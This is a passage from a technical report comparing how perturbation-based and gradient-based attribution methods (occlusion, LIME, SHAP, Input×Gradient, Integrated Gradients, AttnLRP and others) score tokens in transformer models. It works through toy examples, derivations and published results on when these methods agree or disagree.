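| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.10 |

SmoothGrad ranks $x$ first only if the noise is large enough to move a sizable fraction of the copies below 1, where the function's slope is not zero.

In a classifier with two classes, the derivative of the probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the derivative of the difference between the two logits. That factor is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$, about 0.07 when $p = 0.92$ and 0.001 when $p = 0.999$, so the gradients of a confident classifier's probability are tiny. The factor is the same for every token, so it doesn't change the order of the plain gradient's scores. Flat regions deeper in the network do change the order, because they shrink some tokens' gradients more than others. With Integrated Gradients, even the $p(1-p)$ factor can reorder tokens, because it varies along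 the line from the baseline to the input and gives the most weight to gradients where the classifier is undecided.

### Completeness does not settle the split

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the tokens. A method that gave the entire change in output to the first token of every text would satisfy it.

Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add further requirements. An input that doesn't affect the function's output should get zero, the scores for a weighted sum of two models should be the same weighted sum of their scores, and two networks that compute the same function should get the same scores. Drawing on earlier work on cost-sharing in economics, they argue that only methods that integrate gradients along some path meet these requirements and completeness. The path can be straight, or it can be curved and move one token before another.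 The main argument for the straight line is that it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that averages over several paths can also do this. Shapley values are such an average, because each order of adding tokens is a path that moves one token at a time.

Gradient methods can give the same scores as occlusion and SHAP on the four-token model $f = 0.5a + bcd$ from the discussion of LIME and SHAP. Suppose its letters can take any value between 0 and 1. Input×Gradient then gives 0.5 to $a$ and 1 to each of the others, the same as occlusion. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero gives 0.5 to $a$ and $1/3$ to each of the others, the same as SHAP. These matches depend on the formula being linear in each letter separately, and a transformer's output is not linear in its embeddings.

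Han and colleagues similarly link the gradient methods. If Integrated Gradients used only the last stretch of the line from the baseline to the input, its result would approach Input×Gradient as that stretch shrank, provided the baseline is zero. Choosing between the two methods therefore means choosing how much of the line to use.

### Why Input×Gradient does not add up in a transformer

The sum of all Input×Gradient scores is the rate at which the output grows when all embeddings are scaled up by a common factor. If scaling them up by 1 percent raises the output by 1 percent, the sum equals the output and the scores are complete. This holds for a network made only of ReLUs and linear layers without bias terms.

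Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed that two components of a transformer do not. One is the attention head. Its weights depend on the embeddings, so stretching the embeddings changes the weights as well as the vectors they multiply. Write $R(\cdot)$ for the Input×Gradient score of a vector, $x_i$ for the vectors that the head adds up, $x'_j$ for those that supply its queries, $y_j$ for its outputs and $m$ for the match scores that enter the softmax. Under an assumption about centring that serves mainly to shorten the formula, Ali and colleagues obtain

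$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(m, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

The covariance is taken over the tokens, weighted by the attention they receive. It is zero if the match scores are unrelated to the vectors, but the head computes the scores from those vectors, so the two are probably related. The factor 2 appears because a match score is a product of two embeddings, so scaling both up by 1 percent raises the score by about 2 percent.

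An attention head with two tokens shows the excess. The first token's embedding is the number 1, and the second's is −1. The first embedding is the query, and both embeddings serve as keys and values. The match scores are 1 and −1, the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is $0.88 - 0.12 = 0.76$.

| Method | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 1.51 | 0.09 | 1.60 |
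| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | −0.24 | 0.76 |
| Input×Gradient, weights held constant | 0.88 | −0.12 | 0.76 |
| AttnLRP | 0.60 | −0.01 | 0.59 |

The Input×Gradient scores add up to more than twice the output. Even the sign of the second token is in dispute. Its value pulls the output down, but its poor match leaves more attention for the first token, and at this point the second effect is slightly stronger. (The last two rows belong to the repairs described below.)

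The other component is layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range. It subtracts the mean from a set of numbers $x$ and divides by their standard deviation, with a small constant $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathbb{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}}$$

Doubling every number that goes in changes almost nothing in what comes out, so by the stretching argument the scores must add up to almost nothing. Ali and colleagues derive the exact share that survives the step backwards:

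$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]} \sum_i R(y_i)$$

With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and a variance of 1, about one millionth of the total remains. Transformers usually normalise each token's vector separately, so the cancellation happens within each token. If a vector enters the network only through a normalisation layer, the products of its entries and their derivatives add up to nearly zero, however much the token matters. Many transformers also have a residual connection that carries the vector around the layer, which preserves part of the score.

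Ali and colleagues compared the sum of Input×Gradient scores with the model's output in a sentiment classifier and in a graph transformer that recognised handwritten digits. The two did not match in either model, and for the digits the sum moved in almost the opposite direction to the output. Integrated Gradients scores still add up to the difference between a transformer's outputs for the input and the baseline, because the proof requires only a differentiable function.

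### Repairs that follow the layers

Ali and colleagues proposed a repair that treats the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants while computing the gradient, and otherwise runs ordinary Input×Gradient. In code, this takes one call at each place where a quantity is held constant. It was also faster, averaging 0.012 seconds per explanation against 0.017 for ordinary Input×Gradient. The token scores summed to nearly the model's output, and they attributed the small gaps to bias terms in the linear layers.

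The idea comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from 2015. LRP starts with the output value at the last layer and passes it backward layer by layer, dividing it among each layer's inputs by fixed rules that keep the total constant. Holding the attention weights constant turns an attention head into a linear layer, for which LRP already had a rule.

The drawback is that frozen weights receive no credit. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that tokens therefore receive none for supplying the queries. If a word matters because it directs attention to another word, the repaired scores omit that part of its effect. In the two-token head, the second token's score of −0.12 is its value times its weight, which leaves out its effect on how much attention its neighbour receives.

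Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP to send credit through the attention weights as well. Where a head multiplies weights by values, the method gives half of the credit to each factor, which is also the Shapley split of a product with a baseline of zero. It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax. For a match score $m_i$ with attention weight $\alpha_i$, the rule is

$$R(m_i) = m_i \Bigl( R(\alpha_i) - \alpha_i \sum_j R(\alpha_j) \Bigr)$$

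These shares do not add up to the relevance passed back to the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues justify the loss by noting that a softmax over $N$ zeros still returns $1/N$ for each position. Part of its output therefore does not depend on the input, and they assign that part to a constant term rather than to any token. In the two-token head, this removes 0.17 of the 0.76. They say that earlier versions of LRP, which enforced strict conservation at this step, were often numerically unstable.

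AttnLRP treats layer normalisation the same way as Ali and colleagues do, and gives a derivation for that treatment. The two methods differ again at the activation functions between linear layers. AttnLRP passes credit through these unchanged, while the early implementation by Ali and colleagues had no such rule, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

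AttnLRP runs as a modified Input×Gradient in a single backward pass, so it scales to long texts. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it on language models of up to 8 billion parameters, with inputs averaging more than 12,000 tokens on one benchmark. They explained the difference between the logits of a wrong token and a correct alternative, and found the scores informative for some failures but of little use for others. They chose AttnLRP for its faithfulness in published tests, though they noted that it does not strictly conserve relevance.

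An older objection applies to all LRP methods. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks that return identical outputs for every input, and LRP gave them different attributions. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and SHAP would give both networks the same attributions, since they depend only on the function a network computes. The difference should trouble someone who wants to know how the output depends on the words, but it may seem natural to someone who wants to trace the steps of a particular network, though they still have to justify the rule chosen for each step.

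### Points that correspond to no text

Integrated Gradients has a different weakness on text. The point halfway between the embedding of "nap" and a vector of zeros does not correspond to any word. The model never received such vectors in training, but its slopes there count as much toward the score as its slopes at the real sentence. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that the all-zero embedding is not a valid text input, but recommended it as a baseline, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero represents the limit of unimportance. Another baseline might work better, but the points between it and the real embedding would still be artificial.

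*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaced the straight line with a bent path whose intermediate points lie at or near real words. Each embedding entry must still move from its baseline value to its final value without reversing, so that a sum over a few points can approximate the integral. To keep the points evenly spread, *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) places them at equal distances on the straight line, finds the word nearest to each, and adjusts any entries of that word's embedding that would cause a reversal.

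The adjustment moves the point off the word again, so the path passes near real words more often than through them. Because the path is built word by word, replacing every token at once with a neighbour in the vocabulary may also produce a string that nobody would write.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) addresses this second problem by moving one word at a time from the baseline to its real embedding while all other words keep their true values. It recommends the mask token as the baseline for models that learned to fill in masked words. By the same reasoning that proves completeness, the slopes along such a path add up to the output on the full text minus the output with that one word masked, which is the occlusion score with a mask as placeholder. The gradients show how this score is spread over the entries of the embedding, but once they are summed to one number per token, two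 runs of the model would give the same number. The token scores also no longer add up to the change in output between the full text and a fully masked one.

A proposal from 2026 gives up single inputs altogether. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, start with a broad distribution of possible inputs and narrow it step by step until it is concentrated around the real one. At each step they take the model's average output

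$$G(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\theta}[f(z)]$$

where $\theta$ describes the distribution $q_\theta$, and they integrate the gradient of $G$ with respect to $\theta$. The scores are complete for the change in this average output.

Murphy and Shrestha's reason is an artefact they call a "shadow". In a two-dimensional test, they moved a bump in the function around a circle, always far from the input being explained. The input's Integrated Gradients scores changed sharply whenever the bump crossed the straight line between the baseline and the input. The scores from their own method, Reveal-IG, also changed, but much less. This is good evidence that using a straight line can let irrelevant parts of the function affect the scores. They tested Reveal-IG on images and tabular data, so we don't yet know whether it works for language. It also samples each feature independently, which for text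 would mean averaging over many strings of unrelated words.

### GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP

Two other methods have SHAP in their names but compute their scores differently. One of them, GradientSHAP, draws a random baseline from a collection and picks a random point on the line between that baseline and the input. It multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between input and baseline, then averages the results over many draws. This amounts to Integrated Gradients averaged over several baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) derives the form completeness takes with random baselines, which is that the scores add up to the output minus the mean output on the baselines.

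DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed alongside KernelSHAP, builds on DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations on the input with its activations on a reference. It uses the ratio of the change in a unit's output to the change in its input, rather than the slope at one point. In the saturation example the ratio is $(1-0)/(2-0) = 0.5$, and multiplying by the change of 2 gives the correct score of 1. DeepSHAP averages such scores over several references. Sarpong and Commey note that one version of DeepLIFT converges to Integrated Gradients when the increments are small. For larger increments, the ratios do not chain together across layers as derivatives do, so DeepLIFT's scores, like LRP's, depend on how the network is built.

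Sundararajan and colleagues consider $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero for both, where Shapley values and Integrated Gradients differ. The Shapley values are $1/2$ each, because the output rises only when the second input is switched from its baseline to its actual value, and each input is second in half of the orderings. Integrated Gradients gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. GradientSHAP with that single baseline also converges to 1 and 0, although a user might expect Shapley values from its name.

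Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists GradientSHAP with the gradient methods and SHAP with the perturbation methods. A published comparison of "SHAP" with Integrated Gradients may therefore compare methods from different families or two gradient methods. Readers can tell which only if the comparison names the algorithm, such as KernelSHAP, Partition SHAP or GradientSHAP.

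## Why the two families can rank the same tokens differently

The two families rank tokens differently only partly because one deletes words and the other takes derivatives. On the four-token model $0.5a + bcd$, occlusion agreed with Input×Gradient and SHAP agreed with Integrated Gradients, while the two deletion methods, occlusion and SHAP, differed from each other. Comparisons of explainers often build on the distinction between families. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues, for instance, picked methods from several families to expose "cross-family divergence".

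### Eight explainers as one procedure

Han and colleagues showed that eight explainers are special cases of a single procedure. The eight are occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, Input×Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and C-LIME, a continuous variant of LIME. The procedure disturbs the input $x_0$ at random and looks for the linear model $g$ that best imitates the network $f$ on the disturbed inputs:

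$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is the random disturbance, and the loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $g$ and $f$. The weights of $g^*$ are the scores. The loss and the neighbourhood from which $\xi$ is drawn fully describe an explainer.

For occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP, $\xi$ is a mask, weighted differently by each method, and the loss is a squared difference between outputs. (Occlusion's linear model imitates the drop in the output instead of the output itself.)

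For the gradient methods, $\xi$ is continuous and the loss compares slopes:

$$\ell = \lVert \nabla_\xi f(x_\xi) - \nabla_\xi g(\xi) \rVert^2$$

where $x_\xi$ is the disturbed input. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, and the one value that lies closest to a collection of slopes, in squared distance, is their average. Gradient matching therefore returns the average slope over the neighbourhood. Gaussian noise added to the input gives SmoothGrad, with the plain gradient as its limit. A random number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the whole input gives Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, with Input×Gradient as the limit when the range narrows towards 1.

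C-LIME combines Gaussian noise with squared error. It is the only one of the eight that makes continuous changes but needs nothing except outputs.

Methods that add noise to the input give scores on a different scale from methods that multiply the input by a number. On a linear model $f = w^\top x$, the methods that add noise (plain gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME) return the weights $w_i$, while the other five return $w_i x_i$, the weight times the input. Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients therefore give scores on the same scale as the deletion methods.

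Han and colleagues found the same grouping when they trained a small network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country and explained 100 of its predictions. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient gave similar scores, and SmoothGrad and the plain gradient formed a second group. This is weak evidence about transformers because the task was probably close to linear, and the methods within each group have to agree on a linear model. The network's test error was only about 16 percent lower than a linear regression's on the same data.

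The framework also leaves out some common scores. It excludes DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation because their results depend on how a network is built. It also excludes any method that discards the sign, since a score that is never negative cannot recover a negative weight. One such method is the usual version of the plain gradient for text, which scores a token by the length of its gradient vector.

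### The no-free-lunch theorem

No linear model can imitate a non-linear network everywhere. Han and colleagues turned this into a theorem about explainers. Let $d$ be the worst error of the best linear model, taken over all possible inputs:

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x} \ell(f, g, 0, x)$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of linear models. Take any explanation $g^*$, however closely it fits the network on its own neighbourhood. The theorem guarantees that there is another neighbourhood on which its largest error is at least $d$.

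The proof starts from the input where $g^*$ has its largest error. That error is at least $d$, because no linear model has a smaller worst error. We take the points on the straight line from $x_0$ to that input as the second neighbourhood. It contains the input, so the largest error of $g^*$ on it is at least $d$. We assume nothing about the model or the kind of data.

Suppose a model takes two tokens $a$ and $b$, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and outputs their product $ab$. The linear model $a + b - 1$ gives the right output for the full text and for both single removals, which are the only inputs that occlusion uses. For the empty text, it predicts −1, but the output is 0. The best linear model for all four masks is $a/2 + b/2 - 1/4$, which is off by 1/4 on each.

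Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood. That seems right if "best" means the closest imitation of the network. But the theorem doesn't show that explainers disagree much on typical text. Its second neighbourhood is built around the worst possible input, which may be a string nobody would write. The bound applies to the largest error in that neighbourhood, so the average error could be tiny. For a given network, $d$ could also be small.

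The theorem also doesn't cover rankings. Two linear models can fit very differently and still put the tokens in the same order. In the example with $ab$, both linear models give $a$ and $b$ equal weights. Finding out when the order changes requires looking at particular models.

### Tokens at partial strength

Deletion methods and gradient methods are easier to compare if each token has a strength $t_i$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its embedding. At strength 1 the token is fully present, and at strength 0 its embedding is zero. The transformer's output becomes a function of $n$ numbers:

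$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = f(t_1 e_1, \dots, t_n e_n)$$

By the chain rule, the Input×Gradient score of token $i$ is the slope of $F$ with respect to the token's strength $t_i$ when all strengths are 1. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline averages this slope as all the strengths rise together from 0 to 1. If occlusion and SHAP replace removed tokens with zero embeddings, they evaluate $F$ only at points where each strength is either 0 or 1.

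Two small models invented for this report show how the rankings can differ. Each takes two tokens, whose strengths $a$ and $b$ both equal 1 in the full text.

One model outputs $ab$. Removing either token takes the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion scores both tokens 1. Input×Gradient also scores both 1, because the slope with respect to $a$ is $b$, which equals 1 at full strength, and the same holds for $b$ by symmetry. SHAP gives each token $1/2$, because only the token added last changes the output, and each is last in half of the orders. Integrated Gradients also gives each token $1/2$, because the slope is $\alpha$ when both strengths are $\alpha$, and its average between 0 and 1 is $1/2$. The methods form the same pairs on $0.5a + bcd$, where occlusion and Input×Gradient rank $a$ last, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients rank it first.

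The other model outputs $ab^2$. Every mask sets $b$ to 0 or 1, where $b^2 = b$, so this model gives the same output as $ab$ on every mask. No deletion method can distinguish the two models, whatever its kernel, number of copies or tree of chunks. But their slopes differ. At full strength, the slope of $ab^2$ is $b^2 = 1$ with respect to $a$ and $2ab = 2$ with respect to $b$, so Input×Gradient gives 1 and 2. With both strengths at $\alpha$, the slopes are $\alpha^2$ and $2\alpha^2$, so Integrated Gradients, which averages them over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, gives $1/3$ and $2/3$. Both gradient methods therefore rank $b$ above $a$, while deletion methods give the same scores as for $ab$.

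Here the deletion methods only produce a tie. Adding a small term for $a$ alone, so that the output is $ab^2 + 0.25a$, turns the tie into a reversal:

| Method | $ab$: scores of $a$, $b$ | $ab^2$: scores of $a$, $b$ | $ab^2 + 0.25a$: scores of $a$, $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.25, 1 |
| SHAP | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.50 |
| Input×Gradient | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 1.25, 2 |
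| Integrated Gradients | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.58, 0.67 |

In the last column, both deletion methods rank $a$ first and both gradient methods rank $b$ first. LIME also ranks $a$ first, apart from sampling noise, because it treats the two tokens of the product alike and adds the extra term to $a$.

The result for $ab^2$ follows a general rule. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) shows that, from a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, while Shapley values divide it equally. For $x_1^{100} x_2$, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a share of $100/101$ and SHAP gives it one half. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proves that Integrated Gradients is the only attribution method that satisfies both this rule and a continuity condition.

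*Distributing Synergy Functions* calls the uneven split "much more equitable", which is probably true for a quantity such as a temperature or a dose but debatable for words. The models $ab$ and $ab^2$ behave identically when each token is either present or absent, so the exponent is irrelevant to someone who wants to know what would happen without a word. It is at best indirect evidence about what would happen if another word replaced $b$. A model that reacts steeply to the embedding of $b$ may also react strongly when a different word's embedding takes its place, but shrinking an embedding towards zero is not the same as moving it towards a synonym.

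Han and colleagues criticise both families. They argue that a method should recover the model exactly when the model is as simple as the explanation, and they find that none of the eight methods does so in general for discrete inputs with many possible values, such as positions in a text. Masking tests only whether a word is present, and continuous noise produces inputs that are not words. They use sine functions to show how much masking can miss. If the output is $\sin(\pi b)$ for a feature of strength $b$, it is 0 at both $b = 0$ and $b = 1$, so every deletion method gives $b$ a score of zero although the output rises to 1 in between. Integrated Gradients also gives zero, because the rise and the fall cancel, while Input×Gradient gives about −3.14. They suggest designing new methods that use discrete perturbations.

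### Two ways in which attribution paths differ

The small models separate two differences between explainers that are easy to confuse. An explainer can remove whole tokens or scale embeddings continuously. It can also measure one change, starting from the full text, or average changes along the whole path to the baseline.

| | One change at the full text | Average over the whole route |
|---|---|---|
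| Whole tokens removed | Occlusion | SHAP |
| Embeddings scaled continuously | Input×Gradient | Integrated Gradients |

The family determines the row but not the column. (LIME belongs in the top row but in neither column, since it averages over many masks without following a route. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad don't fit the table because they do not measure a change towards a baseline at all.)

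Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues include both SHAP and Input×Gradient, but these methods differ in both family and averaging, so a gap between them could come from either property. The gap between occlusion and Input×Gradient is more informative about the families, provided both methods explain the same output and use the same baseline. Comparing occlusion with SHAP, or Input×Gradient with Integrated Gradients, would show the effect of averaging.

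### From SHAP to Integrated Gradients in small steps

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) traces both SHAP and Integrated Gradients to methods that economists developed for sharing a joint cost. Shapley's original method suits participants who either join or stay out. The Aumann-Shapley method extends it to participants who can take part to any degree, and Integrated Gradients is a version of that extension for models.

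Sundararajan and Najmi represent the possible strengths of $n$ tokens as an $n$-dimensional cube, with the baseline at one corner and the full text at the opposite one. SHAP averages over all paths between these corners that follow the cube's edges, switching on one token at a time. Integrated Gradients uses the straight diagonal path between them.

For a smooth function, Shapley scores approach those of Integrated Gradients as tokens are added in smaller steps. If we divide each token's strength into $m$ equal slices and apply the Shapley value to the slices, half of $a$ may be added before any of $b$. As $m$ grows, the random walks concentrate around the diagonal, which is the path Integrated Gradients follows.

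The model $ab^2$ is simple enough to calculate the whole transition. When a slice of $a$ arrives, the number $K$ of slices of $b$ already present is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $m$. The total score of $a$ is therefore the average of $(K/m)^2$:

$$\phi_a = \frac{1}{m+1} \sum_{K=0}^{m} \left(\frac{K}{m}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{6m}$$

With one slice this is $1/2$, the SHAP score. Two slices give 0.42, ten give 0.35, and as the number of slices grows the value approaches $1/3$, the Integrated Gradients score. For $ab$, the same calculation averages $K/m$ and gives $1/2$ for every $m$. The size of the steps matters only if the output is nonlinear in a token's strength.

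Murphy and Shrestha did something similar numerically on a ring-shaped function of two variables. They divided SHAP's all-or-nothing reveal of each feature into $k$ smaller steps, and as $k$ increased the scores moved from SHAP's towards those of their own continuous method, Reveal-IG. They claim only that step size has a measurable effect, not that smaller steps are better.

Sundararajan and Najmi reduce the choice of step size to a single requirement. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value with a fixed baseline satisfy the same basic conditions, and adding one more condition rules out one of them.

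For the Shapley value, that condition is demand monotonicity, which means that if raising an input never lowers the output, raising it must not lower that input's score. For Integrated Gradients, it is proportionality, which means that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, the scores must be proportional to the inputs. For example, $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ equals 216 at $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 1$. Integrated Gradients splits this into 180 and 36, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs, while the Shapley value splits it into 170 and 46.

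Sundararajan and Najmi find the first result a little more principled, but note that proportionality forces the method to use faded versions of the input. Neither axiom gives much guidance on text, because it is unclear what it would mean for a token to grow, or for one token to be five times as large as another.

### Closed forms for one attention layer

Products of two or three letters are far simpler than a transformer. Lopardo and colleagues worked out the gradient and the LIME scores for a classifier with a single layer of attention, which falls between the two in complexity.

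The match score of token $t$, $m_t = q^\top k_t / \sqrt{d}$, determines its attention weight $\alpha_t$. The token's vote, $u_t = W_\ell v_t$, is the output the head would give if all its attention went to that token, where $W_\ell$ is the last linear layer. With one head, the output is the weighted average of the votes, $f = \sum_s \alpha_s u_s$. With several heads, the formulas below apply to each head and the results are averaged.

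The gradient with respect to the embedding of token $t$ is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_\ell \Bigl( v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s v_s \Bigr) W_k^\top q$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that turn embeddings into value and key vectors. One term describes how the token's vote changes, and the other how its share of attention changes. Multiplying by the embedding gives the Input×Gradient score:

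$$e_t^\top \nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t u_t + \alpha_t m_t (u_t - f)$$

LIME replaces removed words with a placeholder. Write $u_{h,t}$ for the placeholder's vote at position $t$ and $\alpha_{h,t}$ for its attention weight there in a text made up entirely of placeholders. For long texts and many copies, Lopardo and colleagues find that the LIME score is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2} \bigl( \alpha_t u_t - \alpha_{h,t} u_{h,t} \bigr)$$

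Both formulas contain $\alpha_t u_t$, the token's attention times its vote, which may explain why the two methods often pick out some of the same words. The match score enters the LIME formula only through the attention weight, whereas Input×Gradient also uses it as a separate factor. Input×Gradient also compares the token's vote with the output of the whole head, so its score depends directly on the other words. LIME's score depends on the placeholder, which has no counterpart in the gradient.

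If a token's match score is −1, the Input×Gradient formula reduces to $\alpha_t f$. The token's own vote drops out because scaling the embedding up slightly would strengthen the vote but also worsen the match, and the two effects cancel.

A numerical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a head attends to 22 positions, with the query held fixed. Token $A$ has a match score of 1 and a vote of 1. Token $B$ has a vote of 9 but gets little attention because its match score is −1. The other 20 positions and the placeholder have match scores and votes of zero. The output is 0.261.

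| Method | Token $A$ | Token $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.106 | 0.147 |
| SHAP | 0.110 | 0.151 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.108 | 0.153 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.205 | 0.004 |

Three methods from the two families give nearly the same scores and rank $B$ above $A$. LIME is one of them, with about 0.11 for $A$ and 0.15 for $B$, because the effects of the two tokens hardly depend on each other. Only Input×Gradient ranks $A$ first, and it gives $B$ almost nothing. Its score correctly describes the effect of a tiny change in the embedding of $B$, but it fails as an estimate of what $B$ contributes. The reason is much the same as under saturation, where the slope at full strength does not represent the slope along the rest of the route.

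The approximate LIME formula gives 0.18 and 0.22, about 1.5 times what the regression would give. This model is nearly linear in the mask, so LIME's scores should have a factor close to 1 instead of $3/2$. The factor is the same for every token, so the formula still ranks them correctly.

Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier is simple. It has one layer, no residual connections, no layer normalisation and no non-linear steps apart from attention. Their LIME result also assumes that no word occurs twice and that the text is short compared with the model's window. Unused positions in the window still receive attention in their classifier, so replacing a word hardly changes how much attention the other words get, and the formula omits that change. Working transformers normally ignore unused positions, so replacing a word could cause a larger shift in attention among the remaining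 words.

They also trained a classifier with six layers and six heads on film reviews, but compared LIME only with attention weights, not with gradients. For one review, the LIME scores had a correlation of 0.67 with average first-layer attention when their signs were ignored. The formulas show that the two families can diverge inside an attention head, but how these differences add up or cancel over a dozen layers remains open.

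### When explainers must agree

The exact conditions for agreement are strict, but they help to identify the cause of a disagreement.

If the output is a sum of linear terms, one per token, then occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients all return those terms when they use the same baseline, although LIME's penalty shrinks its scores slightly. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad can still give different scores. For example, if a classifier averages the $n$ token embeddings and multiplies the result by one weight vector $w$, every token has the same gradient, $w/n$. The plain gradient therefore gives all tokens equal scores, while the first five methods agree on a ranking.

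Different baselines can reverse the ranking even when the model is linear. Suppose two tokens contribute 3 and −2 relative to a zero embedding, and the mask token would contribute 1 in either position. Input×Gradient returns 3 and −2, while occlusion with the mask token returns 2 and −3. Both results are correct for their baselines, but ranking the tokens by absolute size gives opposite orders.

If the model's output is a sum of nonlinear terms, one per token, the deletion methods still agree with Integrated Gradients. They all score each token by how much its term changes from the baseline to the input. Input×Gradient may give different scores because it relies on the slope at the input.

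For models in which tokens interact, the relevant property is multilinearity. A function is multilinear if it is linear in each token's strength when the others are fixed. For example, $ab$ and $0.5a + bcd$ are multilinear, but $ab^2$ is not. For a multilinear function, a token's slope at full strength equals the drop in output when that token's strength goes to zero, so Input×Gradient equals occlusion. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that the Shapley and Aumann-Shapley methods agree on any sum of a multilinear function and terms that each depend on a single input.

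They also proved the converse, so no other function gives the same scores under both methods for every input and every baseline. The methods can still agree in a single case, such as $a^2b^2$ with a zero baseline, where symmetry makes both give each token one half. Matching scores on one text therefore don't prove that the model has the simple form.

*Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) uses the connection to approximate Shapley values with Integrated Gradients when there are too many inputs for the exact calculation. The approximation isn't guaranteed to work for a transformer, because attention weights and layer normalisation keep the output from being multilinear in the strengths of the tokens. It may still be good on a particular text, as it was in the head with 22 positions, but a user would have to check.

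The remaining case of guaranteed agreement needs no assumption about the form of the model. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proved that C-LIME and SmoothGrad give the same scores in expectation if both use the same Gaussian noise. C-LIME adds noise to the input, records the outputs and fits an ordinary linear regression. Unlike LIME, it uses no masks, weights or penalty term.

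The proof compares two formulas. The slope in a regression is the covariance of the output with the input divided by the variance of the input. For Gaussian noise, a result known as Stein's lemma equates this ratio with the average gradient:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f(z), z_i)}{\sigma^2} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}(z) \right], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(x, \sigma^2 I)$$

C-LIME computes the left side and SmoothGrad computes the right. For example, on $ab^2$ at full strength, both give $a$ a score of $1 + \sigma^2$ and $b$ a score of 2, so both rank $a$ first when $\sigma$ exceeds 1.

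This result shows that an explainer that sees only outputs can reproduce the scores of one that uses derivatives, so access to the model's internals does not explain why the two families rank tokens differently. LIME and SmoothGrad differ on text because LIME deletes words and SmoothGrad adds small amounts of noise to embeddings.

Derivatives do reduce the computation needed. A text of 20 tokens with 128 numbers each has 2,560 inputs, and C-LIME needs at least 2,561 noisy copies before its regression has a unique solution. SmoothGrad gets all 2,560 slopes from each backward pass. In Agarwal and colleagues' bounds, the number of copies sufficient for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs for SmoothGrad, and slightly faster than the number of inputs for C-LIME. In their experiments, on data from areas such as online shopping and finance, both methods needed far fewer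 copies than these bounds suggest, and SmoothGrad converged faster.

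## How settings within one method change the ranking

An explainer's name identifies its formula but not several of its settings, which published comparisons often leave out. One is LIME's kernel width, which could flip the sign of a word's score. Others affect both perturbation and gradient methods: what replaces a missing token, which output the scores refer to, how a vector is reduced to one number, and which units receive a score.

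### What stands for a missing token

When a deletion method removes a token, it can close the gap, insert a mask or padding token, set the embedding to zero, or use a language model to generate a replacement that fits. Integrated Gradients requires a similar choice for its baseline.

Removing a token and closing the gap can change the meaning of the remaining text. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for language models that read table rows as text, gives the example of removing the "5" from "Age: 50", which turns the age into 0. Placeholders avoid this problem but produce out-of-distribution inputs, meaning text unlike anything in the training data. A model may react to the unnatural text as well as to the missing word.

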